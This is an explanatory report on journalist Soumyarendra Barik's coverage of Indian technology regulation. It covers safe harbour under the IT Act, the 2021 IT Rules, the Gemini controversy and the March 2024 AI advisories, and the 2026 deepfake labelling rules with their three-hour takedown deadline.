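# Soumyarendra Barik's reporting on India's AI rules and deepfake regulation

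## The reporter and the law behind his stories

Soumyarendra Barik is an Indian journalist who covers technology policy for The Indian Express, a national English-language daily separate from The New Indian Express. He reports on what the Indian government requires of technology companies, including which posts they must take down, how they must label video made with AI, and who is held responsible in court when something goes wrong. Most of these requirements come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, usually shortened to MeitY or the IT ministry.

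Many of the companies affected are foreign, which is one reason to follow the subject from outside India. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* noted that an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Google's chatbot, Gemini, caused an uproar on Indian social media in February 2024, shortly before an election in which almost one billion people could vote. The dispute was about whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes, a question that other countries face too.

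Little information about Barik's career is public. Wizikey's *Best journalists writing on Open Source in India*, a directory for public-relations teams, lists him at The Indian Express covering technology and IT, but gives no job title or joining date. Before that he wrote for Entrackr, an Indian news site that covers start-ups and technology policy. Its archive has about forty of his bylines from March to November 2021, which show fairly clearly what interested him before AI became a regulatory subject.

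Many of Barik's stories depend on the wording of a rule. New government rules required large platforms to appoint an employee as grievance officer. In June 2021 he reported that Facebook's contact address for its Indian grievance officer was that of a law firm, and a day later, in an exclusive, that WhatsApp's grievance officer was not a company employee. Other pieces covered people affected by software. Entrackr's archive of longer articles lists an August 2021 feature on food delivery workers, "When algorithms dictate your work", an explainer on the Pegasus spyware, and a story about children crossing state borders to get a good enough connection for online classes.

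This report draws on the full text of only two of Barik's articles, a June 2021 news report on Twitter and a November 2021 exclusive on the data protection bill. For his other Entrackr articles, the evidence is only a headline and a date, which is enough to establish what he covered but not to judge how well. His work at The Indian Express is even harder to identify. The newspaper's February 2024 story that the government was preparing a notice to Google over Gemini is known only through other outlets, including Outlook India's *Govt likely to issue notice to Google over AI platform's malicious response* and Editorji's *Govt to send notice to Google over Gemini AI's problematic response*. Both credit the newspaper but neither names a reporter, so the story can't be attributed to Barik on present evidence.

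### How the law treats a platform

India's Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000, mainly to give electronic records and contracts legal standing. Section 79, the part that now matters most to social media companies, protects an "intermediary", meaning a service that stores, carries or hosts other people's information. Under this protection, which lawyers call safe harbour, a user who posts something unlawful is liable for it, but the intermediary is not.

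To qualify for the protection, a service must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. It must also take down unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly, so a platform has to act on an order from a court or a government authority but not on an ordinary complaint. The platform must also follow the government's guidelines for intermediaries, a condition that Digital Planet's *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) places at the core of how India governs platforms.

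Those guidelines are the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules for short. Rule 3 applies to every intermediary. It lists kinds of content that users may not post, requires removal on a valid order, and sets deadlines for dealing with complaints. A ministerial reply in the records of the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, gave the deadlines as they stood that February: 72 hours to resolve most complaints about prohibited content, and 24 hours to remove nudity, sexual images or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", when the person shown complains. So on this point the Rules ask for more than the Supreme Court did in 2015, since a private person's complaint is enough to start the clock. (An amendment of February 2026 added duties for AI-made material and a much shorter deadline for official orders.)

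Rule 4 adds duties for "significant" social media intermediaries, those with more than five million registered users in India. They must appoint three officers in the country: a chief compliance officer, a contact person for the police, and a grievance officer.

Under Rule 7, a platform that ignores these requirements loses the protection of Section 79. According to Anand and Rampal (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a platform that breaks the Rules or defies an order becomes liable along with the true source of the infringing content. Suppose a user uploads a faked video of an actor promoting a fraudulent investment. Safe harbour would let the platform have the actor's claim against it thrown out. A platform that has lost safe harbour has to defend the case, though the actor must still show that the platform broke some law. Losing this defence can cost a company nothing or a great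 deal, depending on who sues. Perhaps unsurprisingly, by September 2021 Barik was reporting, according to his headline in Entrackr, that the government was considering fines.

All of this assumes that the service is an intermediary. It is not obvious that Section 79 covers a chatbot, which composes its own answers rather than displaying what users write, as a social network does. The government has declined to give a general answer. It told Parliament in July 2026 that the matter depends on each service's nature and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

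### Twitter in June 2021

Twitter's case was the first big test of the new Rules and one of Barik's bigger stories that year. The extra duties for large platforms took effect on 26 May 2021, and a minister later confirmed in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2021) that Twitter had not filled the three posts. On 16 June, Entrackr published Barik's report, "Twitter loses safe harbour protections over non compliance with IT Rules: Govt sources".

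In his opening sentence, Barik reported that Twitter had already lost its immunity, attributing this to two unnamed senior officials. One told him that Twitter was "now responsible for the content users post on its platform". Twitter would neither confirm nor deny this, and said that it had retained an interim compliance officer. Barik also quoted a more cautious tweet by Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the IT minister, who wrote that Twitter had failed to comply with the guidelines but did not say that it had lost its immunity.

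Later in the article, Barik turned to the legal objections. Divij Joshi, an independent lawyer, told him that the immunity applies message by message and that losing it does not automatically make a company liable. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, made the more basic point that courts, not the government, decide whether a company is an intermediary. Barik ended with a police case in Uttar Pradesh over a viral video of an assault on an elderly Muslim man, and suggested that the case could be the company's first test without immunity.

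The objectors had the stronger argument. The News Minute's *Has Twitter lost its legal immunity in India* reported that government sources had circulated the same claim to the media that day, and that experts did not accept it. Lawyers who spoke to Rest of World for *The limits of Modi's power to control Twitter* called the threat essentially hollow, again because the power lay with the courts. The government did not put its position on record until July, in an affidavit to the Delhi High Court, and Scroll.in pointed out that Twitter would still lose its protection only if the court agreed. So the headline and first line presented the government's side of a legal dispute as settled. To Barik's credit, the full story gave readers enough information to see this, but plenty of readers stop before the end.

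Barik also made a minor legal error when he wrote that a platform that breaks the rules loses its "intermediary status" under Rule 7, a phrase close to the one government sources were using. Rule 7 removes the platform's immunity, but the company is still an intermediary and keeps all the duties of one.

In September Barik reported that the government had told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had appointed the officers. The validity of the Rules is still in dispute. Seventeen petitions against them were pending before the Delhi High Court in October 2025, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025). X, formerly Twitter, was then preparing to appeal against a Karnataka High Court ruling. Officials had been using Section 79 together with Rule 3(1)(d) to send platforms takedown notices, and X argued that Section 79 was written to exempt platforms from liability and cannot also be used to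 order removals.

### Acts, rules, drafts and advisories

Stories on this beat often begin with the government "issuing" or "planning" something, and a great deal depends on what that something is.

An act is a law that Parliament has passed. A rule is also law, but a ministry writes it under a power that an act gives the government. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, classes the guidelines for intermediaries as delegated legislation, the usual term for such rules. A rule binds once the government notifies it, that is, publishes it in the official gazette, and it needs no vote in Parliament before it takes effect. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the act it rests on. This route is fast, which helps explain why India has dealt with AI largely through the IT Rules. According to another ministerial reply to the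 Rajya Sabha (2024), the government notified them in February 2021 and amended them in October 2022 and April 2023. It amended them again in February 2026.

Passing an act takes longer than amending rules. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said in July 2026 that India had used the IT Rules and other existing law to deal with AI, and that the time had probably come for separate legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper, which would come before any draft bill, had not appeared by 6 December (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

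A draft rule is a proposal that the ministry publishes for comment, and nobody has to obey it. On 21 April 2026, for instance, MeitY proposed that labels on AI-generated content stay visible for the content's entire duration and gave the public until 7 May to respond, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The ministry can change such a draft, drop it or leave it pending.

Barik also made something of a speciality of drafts from parliamentary committees. Over two days in November 2021, he published three exclusives on what a joint committee planned to recommend on the personal data protection bill. In the one on platforms, which Entrackr published on 12 November, he reported that the committee wanted to regulate social media companies as publishers, responsible for their content much as newspapers are. He cited a person with direct knowledge of the report, unnamed because the document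 was confidential, and someone read the draft out to Entrackr. The draft would also have required platforms to verify any user who applied with the right documents and made them responsible for what unverified accounts posted.

The article put liability first and spent several paragraphs on what safe harbour is for. Barik raised substantial objections himself and quoted no outside critic. He wrote that removing safe harbour looked almost impossible given the volume of posts, that platforms under pressure tend to remove legitimate speech, and that it was unclear why a committee on data protection was dealing with social media at all. Facebook declined to comment and Twitter did not reply in time. He tied the conditions of safe harbour to Section 69A, but that section is the Act's separate power to block content.

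Barik was right on the main point, and early. Business Standard's *Parliamentary panel recommends new regulator for social media platforms* reported the same recommendation later that month, and The Wire's *Govt Panel's Report on Data Protection Bill Recommends Tougher Norms* shows that the final report in December confirmed it. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now called the proposal a first for any data protection law, which was roughly the oddity Barik had noticed. Another of the three exclusives, "House panel okays limiting exemptions to govt in data protection bill", has held up less well, judging by its headline. The Wire found that the final report recommended no major dilution of the government's exemptions. Either the committee settled for a small change or the draft changed, and reporting from drafts always carries that risk. The government withdrew the bill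 in August 2022, and the plan to treat platforms as publishers never became law.

An advisory is formally the weakest of these instruments and has caused the most confusion. It is a letter in which the ministry tells companies how it expects them to behave. *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. When MeitY sent one on AI models in March 2024, ministers called it non-binding. The law firm JSA, in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, doubted whether the IT Rules gave the ministry any power to issue advisories on AI governance. More than two years later, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) still lists the legal force of the revised advisory as less clear than that of legislation or notified rules.

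Companies still pay attention to these advisories. The ministry usually presents them as interpretations of existing duties. Ignoring an advisory breaks no law in itself, but if a court later accepts the ministry's interpretation, the platform will have been in breach of the Rules all along and its safe harbour will be in doubt. Requests can also become law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the 2024 advisories, which asked platforms to label synthetic content, with the rules of February 2026, which require it.

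In August 2026, an official told Hindustan Times that the IT ministry (MeitY) might separately notify a proposed rule requiring intermediaries to comply with its advisories, clarifications, standard operating procedures and guidelines or risk legal action (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). If it did, an advisory would bind platforms much as a rule does, though it needs no draft, comment period or gazette notice.

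## Google's Gemini and the AI advisories of March 2024

The Gemini dispute began in February 2024, when an X user posted screenshots of the chatbot's answers. In one, Gemini was asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and answered that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the Reuters Institute. It responded to a similar question about Donald Trump only by calling elections a complex topic and suggesting Google Search. Another X user, quoted by Outlook India, complained that Google had trained Gemini to treat "American non-allies" differently from Americans.

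The screenshots are weak evidence for that. Google was probably already blocking election questions about American candidates, which would explain the Trump reply. The Modi answer also changed when the question was repeated. Kumar (2024), in *Indian Gov to Send Notice to Google Regarding Alleged ‘Illegal’ Response*, described a second attempt, in which Gemini said that some critics called Modi a fascist but that there was no consensus, and a third, which got no answer. India's rules for platforms are mostly about removing content, but a chatbot composes a new reply each time, so there was no fixed post that anyone could order Google to remove.

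Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for IT, replied on X that the answers were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and of several unspecified provisions of the criminal code. Rule 3(1)(b) covers what users post, but Gemini had written the answer about Modi.

The Indian Express then reported, citing an unnamed senior official, that the ministry was about to send Google a notice. According to afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*, which relayed the report, the official said the ministry would ask Google why Gemini was producing "such problematic views on certain individuals". If the answers were unsatisfactory, the official said, "they will stand to be prosecuted". The official also called this a second offence. The year before, a user had complained that the chatbot, then called Bard, would not summarise an article from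 a conservative outlet.

Judging by Kumar's close paraphrase, the newspaper presented the notice as part of a struggle between lawmakers and technology companies over whether services like Gemini and ChatGPT should have safe harbour. This explained the stakes better than treating the notice as a quarrel about an insult to the prime minister would have. The copies of the newspaper's two later stories on the advisories that appear on other sites also lack a byline, so Barik's authorship of those is unconfirmed too.

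Google probably received a notice, though the evidence comes only from Chandrasekhar, who told the Times of India that the ministry had sent one and that Google had replied, "Sorry, the platform is unreliable". Both *‘Sorry’ Google Apologises To India Over Gemini’s Results On PM Modi* (2024), on India.com, and The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* rely on that interview, so they don't confirm each other. Grover (2024), in *Google gets 2nd warning over AI bias by Gemini*, reported in the Financial Express that the ministry had issued a "warning" on 23 February, its second to Google in four months. The warning Grover described closely resembles the minister's post on X and may have been only that post.

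### The advisory of 1 March

On 1 March, a week after the minister's post, MeitY sent a letter to intermediaries and platforms. It formally followed up a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, but went much further. Achiverai's *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment* quotes the letter's most disputed sentence, which allowed companies to offer "under-testing/unreliable" AI models to people in India only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India".

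In the same letter, the ministry also told companies to label the output of such models as possibly wrong. The IAPP notes that the ministry suggested a consent pop-up to tell users this. Companies had to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or "threaten the integrity of the electoral process", a phrase quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). They also had to embed metadata (identifying information stored inside a file) in AI-generated material so that others could trace its origin. All of this applied immediately, and each company had 15 days to send the ministry an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report".

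The permission requirement was hard to interpret. "Under-testing" presumably meant a model still on trial, but "unreliable" could describe any language model, since they all sometimes produce false statements. On that reading, every chatbot in India needed a government permit. The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information* cited the vagueness of these terms as one reason to doubt that the advisory was lawful.

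The Indian Express was also early with this story. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, credited it with the news and summarised its report. The summary begins with the requirement that AI platforms not break Indian law or endanger the election, then mentions the need for permission. If the newspaper used the same order, it put the government's stated purpose before the new and more startling demand for permission.

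At first, ministers did not play down the letter. According to News Arena India (2024), Chandrasekhar said on 2 March that the main reason for it was the integrity of the coming general election, and signalled that legislation would follow. In remarks carried by ThePrint, Chandrasekhar rejected Google's defence that Gemini was still on trial, calling it "certainly not an excuse to escape from prosecution" and saying that nobody could escape accountability "by apologising later".

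### Two weeks of retreat

The loudest complaints came from American technology firms and investors. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a "travesty". Researchers also objected, and *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) described the advisory as a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

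On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory was for large platforms and did not apply to startups. *India Advises Pre-Approval for New AI Deployments by Tech Firms*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the minister limited the duty to "significant" platforms without defining the word. The IT Rules do define a significant social media intermediary, by its number of registered users, but it is unclear how that definition would apply to a company that offers a chatbot and no social network. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, narrowed the advisory by subject, saying that it concerned AI on social media and not AI for farming or health care.

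Neither limit appeared in the letter, which was addressed to all "intermediaries and platforms." The IAPP and The Quint both questioned whether a minister could create an exemption by posting on X. A startup would have had good reason to worry, because in a court dispute it would have had to rely on that post to show it was exempt.

Chandrasekhar also described asking permission, labelling and obtaining users' consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Advisory Applicable To Big Platforms, Not On Start-Ups*. Warnings and consent may well help a company in court, but it is doubtful that government permission would, since nothing in Section 79 protects a product on the ground that a ministry approved it.

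On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory, "presumably due to industry concerns", the law firm AZB & Partners wrote in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The new advisory dropped the requirement for government approval but kept most of the substance, according to AZB & Partners and Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*.

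| | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for untested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Labels warning that output may be wrong | Required | Kept |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Required | Kept |
| Means of identifying synthetic media | Required | Kept |
| Compliance | Immediate | Immediate |
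| Stated legal basis | Due diligence under the IT Rules | The same |

The startup exemption no longer mattered much because the demand that had alarmed startups was gone. The letter still covered only intermediaries and platforms so, as worded, it did not apply to developers that built models but ran no public service.

The Indian Express had the new text, and its news report, *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI*, survives in full on another site. The report opens with the government's retreat, which the newspaper said it had "learnt" of, and quotes the sentence that replaced the permission requirement. It describes the backlash in the middle and quotes Srinivas and Casado, but no minister or official defending the change, no Indian startup and no lawyer.

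The story is best in its last paragraphs, where the newspaper pointed out that the ministry had issued the new advisory under the same due diligence rules as the old one, so the worry about overreach remained. It added that the dispute was partly about how the government viewed chatbot answers it disliked, whether or not they were unlawful. It also reported doubts about the legal basis, because India's technology laws do not directly cover large language models, but it did not say who had raised them. The headline suggested that the problem had gone away, and readers had to reach the end to learn that half of it remained. Barik's 2021 story on Twitter also put its legal doubts near the end.

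The newspaper's claim that the first advisory "did have an effect" needs more caution. It based the claim on Google's announcement, days later, that it would restrict the election questions Gemini answers in India. The timing fits, but the screenshots from February show Gemini already declining a question about Trump because it concerned elections, so Google had such a policy before MeitY sent the advisory. The advisory may have hastened the policy's arrival in India, though Google cited only "an abundance of caution".

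### Could the ministry require permission by letter?

Apar Gupta, a lawyer who co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, raised the central objection when he asked, as The Wire reported, under which legal power the ministry had issued the advisory.

In the letter, the ministry relied on the due diligence section of the IT Rules. Its reasoning must have been roughly that a platform has to make reasonable efforts to keep unlawful material off its service, that a company releasing an unreliable model to the public is not making reasonable efforts, and that the company must therefore ask the government first. The second step is at least arguable for some models. The third doesn't follow, because a company can also take care by testing a model, filtering its output or warning its users. Two weeks later the ministry itself settled for warnings. The government can add conditions to safe harbour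 by making rules, but MeitY had made no rule on this point.

The unsettled status of chatbots under Section 79 further weakened the ministry's position. If Google is an intermediary when it runs Gemini, its duty is to restrain its users, who were not the problem. If Google is instead the author of what Gemini produces, it has no safe harbour to lose, but neither the due diligence rules nor an advisory based on them applies to it. A lawyer interviewed for *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), said the Act's existing categories were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

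The government told critics that the advisory was only an advisory, not a regulatory framework, and The Wire put that reply in a headline. This answers Gupta's question in a way, because a ministry needs no special power to write a letter that binds nobody. But if the advisory was not binding, "explicit permission" had no legal meaning, and any company could have launched its model without asking.

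It is hard to believe the ministry wanted companies to understand it that way. It had demanded immediate compliance and a written report. Chandrasekhar had called the new requirements "the future of regulation" in India, and an official had talked about prosecuting Google the week before. A company with a large business in India had good reason to comply without testing the point in court. So Gupta had the stronger legal argument, and the government's reply, though correct, did not remove the practical pressure to comply.

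### Why the ministry changed course

In April 2023, less than a year before the advisory, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. The Indian Express, like ministers, said the election was the reason for the move to require prior approval. Its 15 March story did not mention the earlier assurance.

Mohanty and Sahu found another explanation in anonymous interviews with seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and scholars. One official suggested that the 1 March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea, but did not name the agency. The claim rests on a single unnamed source, and MeitY's officials had an interest in disowning a fiasco. Still, it fits the rest of their evidence. They describe a government divided on the subject, with MeitY favouring a light touch and another official who worked on AI policy complaining that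 the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. The claim would also help explain why two ministers spent the following days narrowing an advisory that their own ministry had just sent.

Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, took a kinder view. In *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), he argued that issuing and then withdrawing the advisory showed the "nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach. His argument has some merit, because AI changes quickly, officials will make mistakes, and they can undo a mistake in an advisory in two weeks, while one in an act of Parliament might take years.

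The ministry could have found this mistake by showing a draft to a few startups before sending it. *Beyond the AI Advisory*, from CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reached a similar conclusion, which carries more weight because CeRAI was sympathetic to the ministry. CeRAI thought the 1 March advisory was timely, given the election and the number of AI tools already in use, but still took the "unfortunate back and forth" as a sign that the government needed to consult more. A later Tech Policy Press article, *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, called the advisory "ill-conceived".

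Nachiappan's account also fits the permission requirement better than the rest of the letter. The ministry dropped that requirement, which had embarrassed it abroad, but kept the duties on bias, elections, labelling and synthetic media, on the same contested legal basis. Mohanty and Sahu found the replacement advisory still in force that November, months after the election that ministers had cited as the reason for it.

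## Deepfakes, labels and the three-hour takedown deadline

In November 2023, a deepfake video that put the Indian film actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread widely on social media. Delhi Police later arrested its creator, according to the OECD's *Rashmika Mandanna speaks out against viral deepfake video* (2024). Mandanna asked for more support for victims, especially college students, few of whom could expect help from a government minister.

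The ministry reacted within about a day. The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row* relayed an Indian Express report that MeitY had told platforms to take down misleading AI-made content, such as deepfakes, within 24 hours. The ministry had also cited Section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation online with up to three years in prison.

The Quint credits the newspaper without naming a reporter. Sify, an Indian technology site, does the same when it quotes the newspaper's coverage of the final rules in February 2026. Barik may have written either of the newspaper stories they cite.

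The 24-hour deadline already applied to complaints of impersonation, as a ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha (2023) confirmed that December. It is narrower than a general duty to remove misleading AI content, because it applies only after someone complains. Section 66D is aimed mainly at the impersonator. The advisory was therefore mostly a reminder, and The News Minute's *File FIRs, use remedies under IT Rules* called it the ministry's second. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, told victims to file a first information report, which opens a police case in India, and to use the remedies the Rules already gave them.

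Another advisory followed on 26 December. Its main aim, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023), was strict adherence to the existing Rules. Chandrasekhar then said that platforms would have to follow "very clear and explicit rules" on deepfakes, Verdict reported, and that India had been "woken up early" to the danger because so many of its people were online. Those rules took about two more years. In the meantime, the ministry relied on letters, including the March 2024 advisories, which asked for labels on synthetic media.

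### The draft of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 MeitY published a non-binding draft amendment to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information", its term for AI-made or AI-altered content. On the same day it notified a separate, binding change to Rule 3(1)(d), which covers official takedown notices. Digital India, the government's technology programme, lists that change as taking effect on 15 November.

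The draft required services that let people make synthetic content to label it and embed permanent metadata in the file. Large platforms had to ask each uploader whether the content was synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the content if it was. BOOM's *MeitY's Draft AI Rules Seek Transparency But Could Stifle Free Speech* explained that the labels and metadata had to be impossible to remove or tamper with, and that platforms knowingly hosting unlabelled synthetic content could be in breach.

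The size of the label attracted the most attention. It had to cover at least 10% of an image, or run through the first 10% of an audio clip. On a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a full-width label would be 192 pixels high. In a three-minute recording, the notice would take up the first 18 seconds.

Anyone can measure a notice of fixed size, and a platform can't hide it in a corner in pale grey type. But the draft required the notice on almost anything a computer created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic. Read literally, that included a retouched holiday photo, which would have carried the same banner as a forged speech by a politician. People who see the banner on so many pictures will probably stop noticing it. The audio rule had a more basic flaw, since anyone could cut off the first tenth of a recording and pass on the rest.

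The ministry asked for comments by 6 November, according to Outlook Money's *Government Proposes Mandatory Labelling Of AI Generated Content* (2025). In its submission, WITNESS (2025), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, welcomed the aim of transparency. Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance and Policy Project told BOOM that the draft was "an important first step rather than a complete regulatory framework".

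### What the final rules changed

MeitY notified the amendment on 10 February 2026 and it took effect on 20 February, which gave companies ten days to prepare.

| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information made or altered to appear authentic | Audio and visual material that could pass for a real person or event |
| Exemptions | None | Routine editing, accessibility work, some educational or illustrative material |
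| Label | 10% of the image, or first 10% of the audio | "Prominent", no fixed size |
| Metadata | Permanent | Permanent where feasible |
| User declaration and platform check | Required of large platforms | Kept |
| Removal after an official order | 36 hours | 3 hours |

Under the new definition, material must appear real, authentic or true, and must show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for the real thing. A realistic AI video of the prime minister announcing a bank holiday meets both conditions, while an AI cartoon of him fails the second. The definition doesn't cover AI-written text, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* noted, so a fabricated news article written by AI needs no label.

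The exemptions cover routine edits, such as those made to a holiday photo. *AI assisted content for educational purpose clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (Outlook Money, 2026) lists the ministry's examples, which include removing background noise, steadying a shaky video and correcting colour. The edit must not materially change the meaning of the original. This condition matters because even a "technical" edit, such as cropping or slowing down a video, can be quite misleading.

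The ministry relaxed its labelling proposal in response to public comments, but it tightened the takedown deadline without warning. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* reported that the draft had kept the existing 36 hours for official orders. The public had therefore commented on the width of labels, but not on the twelvefold cut in the time allowed for removing a post.

The three-hour deadline also applies beyond deepfakes, to any information that a court or authorised official has identified as unlawful. DW pointed out that officials can rely on any Indian law, including those on national security and public order. Headlines that called the change a crackdown on deepfakes were accurate about the labels but understated the scope of the deadline.

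### One fake video, step by step

Suppose someone makes a realistic video of an actor insulting a religious group and uploads it to a large platform on a Monday morning. The ministry's questions and answers, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, explain most of how the rules would apply to the video.

The AI service used to make the video has the first duties, if it counts as an intermediary. It must take measures to stop users from producing unlawful synthetic content, and label and tag the lawful synthetic content they produce. Neither step helps if the person who made the video ran a freely available model on a home computer.

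When someone uploads the video, the platform must ask whether it is synthetic. If the uploader lies and says no, the platform must still check that answer with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", usually software. The Rules set no deadline in hours for this check because the platform must finish it before publishing the video.

If the software recognises the fake, the platform should block it, not just label it. Labels are for permissible synthetic content, and adding one does not make it permissible to impersonate someone to cause trouble. A lawful AI video, such as one the actor had agreed to for an advertisement, would go up with a prominent label.

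If the software misses the fake and the first complaint or order reaches the platform at noon, the deadline depends on who sent it.

| What arrives at noon on Monday | Deadline under the old rules | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's complaint of impersonation | Noon on Tuesday | 2 p.m. on Monday |
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | Midnight on Tuesday night | 3 p.m. on Monday |
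| A viewer's complaint that the video is prohibited content | Noon on Thursday | Midnight on Tuesday night |
| Most other complaints | 15 days later | 7 days later |

After removing the video, the platform must act against the uploader. It can suspend the account, and it must preserve evidence for any investigation and, where the law requires it, disclose the uploader's identity to the actor or the authorities.

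The actor's quickest remedy is the two-hour complaint, which doesn't require an official, so the three-hour deadline is not the main protection for someone in Mandanna's position. Every deadline starts running only when a complaint or order arrives. If the video went up at nine and nobody complained until noon, it could spread for three hours before any deadline applied. Only the check at upload addresses those hours, and its effectiveness depends on the detection software.

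### Is three hours too short?

Officials say a 36-hour deadline was too slow once content had gone viral, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. It's hard to disagree. A forged video released on the eve of a vote can mislead voters well before a day and a half is up, and removing a pornographic fake after two days does little for the woman whose face appears in it. Sify noted that such fakes disproportionately target women and children. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw made a broader political argument while the rules were still in draft, telling Parliament that fake news and deepfakes were a "serious threat" to democracy and that some on social media did not wish to follow the Constitution, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*.

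Critics mostly accept that fakes spread quickly, but they question how much a company can do in three hours. The industry associations Broadband India Forum and NASSCOM argued that the deadline leaves no time for "multiple internal checks, validation and cross-functional approvals", according to Sify. Both have an obvious interest in longer deadlines, but the practical point is sound, because a notice can arrive in the middle of the night, in any of India's languages, about a post whose meaning depends on a local quarrel.

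The most useful objection in the coverage comes from Rahil Chatterjee of the law firm Ikigai Law. He told The Indian Express, as relayed by Sify, that there "is often no clear or immediate test for illegality" and that messages from law enforcement are not always straightforward. It is usually obvious whether a clip shows a naked person, but a court can take months to decide whether it is defamatory or a threat to public order.

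A platform that is unsure whether a post is lawful also has more reason to remove it than to leave it up. If it leaves up a post that turns out to be unlawful, it may lose safe harbour, but the amendment states that removing material in compliance with the Rules, including with automated tools, does not endanger that protection. A company with three hours and thousands of notices will therefore tend to err on the side of removal. Software is particularly bad at recognising satire, but LiveLaw's *Three Hours To Comply* concluded that the design of the rules pushes platforms towards moderation by algorithm.

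*Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (Open Magazine, September 2026) describes a good test case for the Rules, an AI video of the chief minister dancing that attracted millions of views. It was a joke, but it realistically depicted a real person doing something he had not done, which is close to the definition in the Rules. The exemptions do not include satire. A clear label would probably satisfy the labelling duty, but if the chief minister had complained of impersonation, the platform would have had two hours to decide whether the video was lawful.

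Under the proportionality standard in Indian constitutional law, as LiveLaw sets it out, a restriction on speech needs a legitimate aim, a rational connection to that aim, no less restrictive alternative, and procedural safeguards. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick Tock Takedown* cites *Puttaswamy* (2017) for the requirement to use the least intrusive means, and *Anuradha Bhasin* (2020), a case on internet restrictions in Jammu and Kashmir, for the requirement that restrictions be open to review.

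The three-hour deadline passes the first two parts fairly easily. It is weaker on the third, since the ministry could have limited the very short deadline to intimate images, impersonation and court orders, and allowed more time for officials' notices about political speech. In those first three cases, there is either less to decide or a judge has already decided it. On safeguards, the government can point out that a notice from an official must now give reasons. Singh answers that reasons are of little use to a platform or user with almost no time to challenge them before the post disappears.

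So the government has the better argument on the two-hour rule for victims, and the critics have the better one on officials' notices, although a single amendment introduced both. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* came close to this view. It granted that fast removal may prevent irreversible harm but warned of opaque censorship, and added that the costs may keep smaller platforms out of the market. A startup with ten employees can't afford round-the-clock moderators the way a large company can. Nobody has yet published figures on how many lawful posts the deadline has removed, so both sides are guessing at the size of the problem.

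How much space The Indian Express gave each side is also uncertain. Other outlets relay only the ministry's instruction from 2023 and Chatterjee's objection from 2026. The newspaper evidently published a specific legal objection, but another site's quotation of it doesn't show how prominently it appeared in the article.

### Later proposals, and an old rule reported as new

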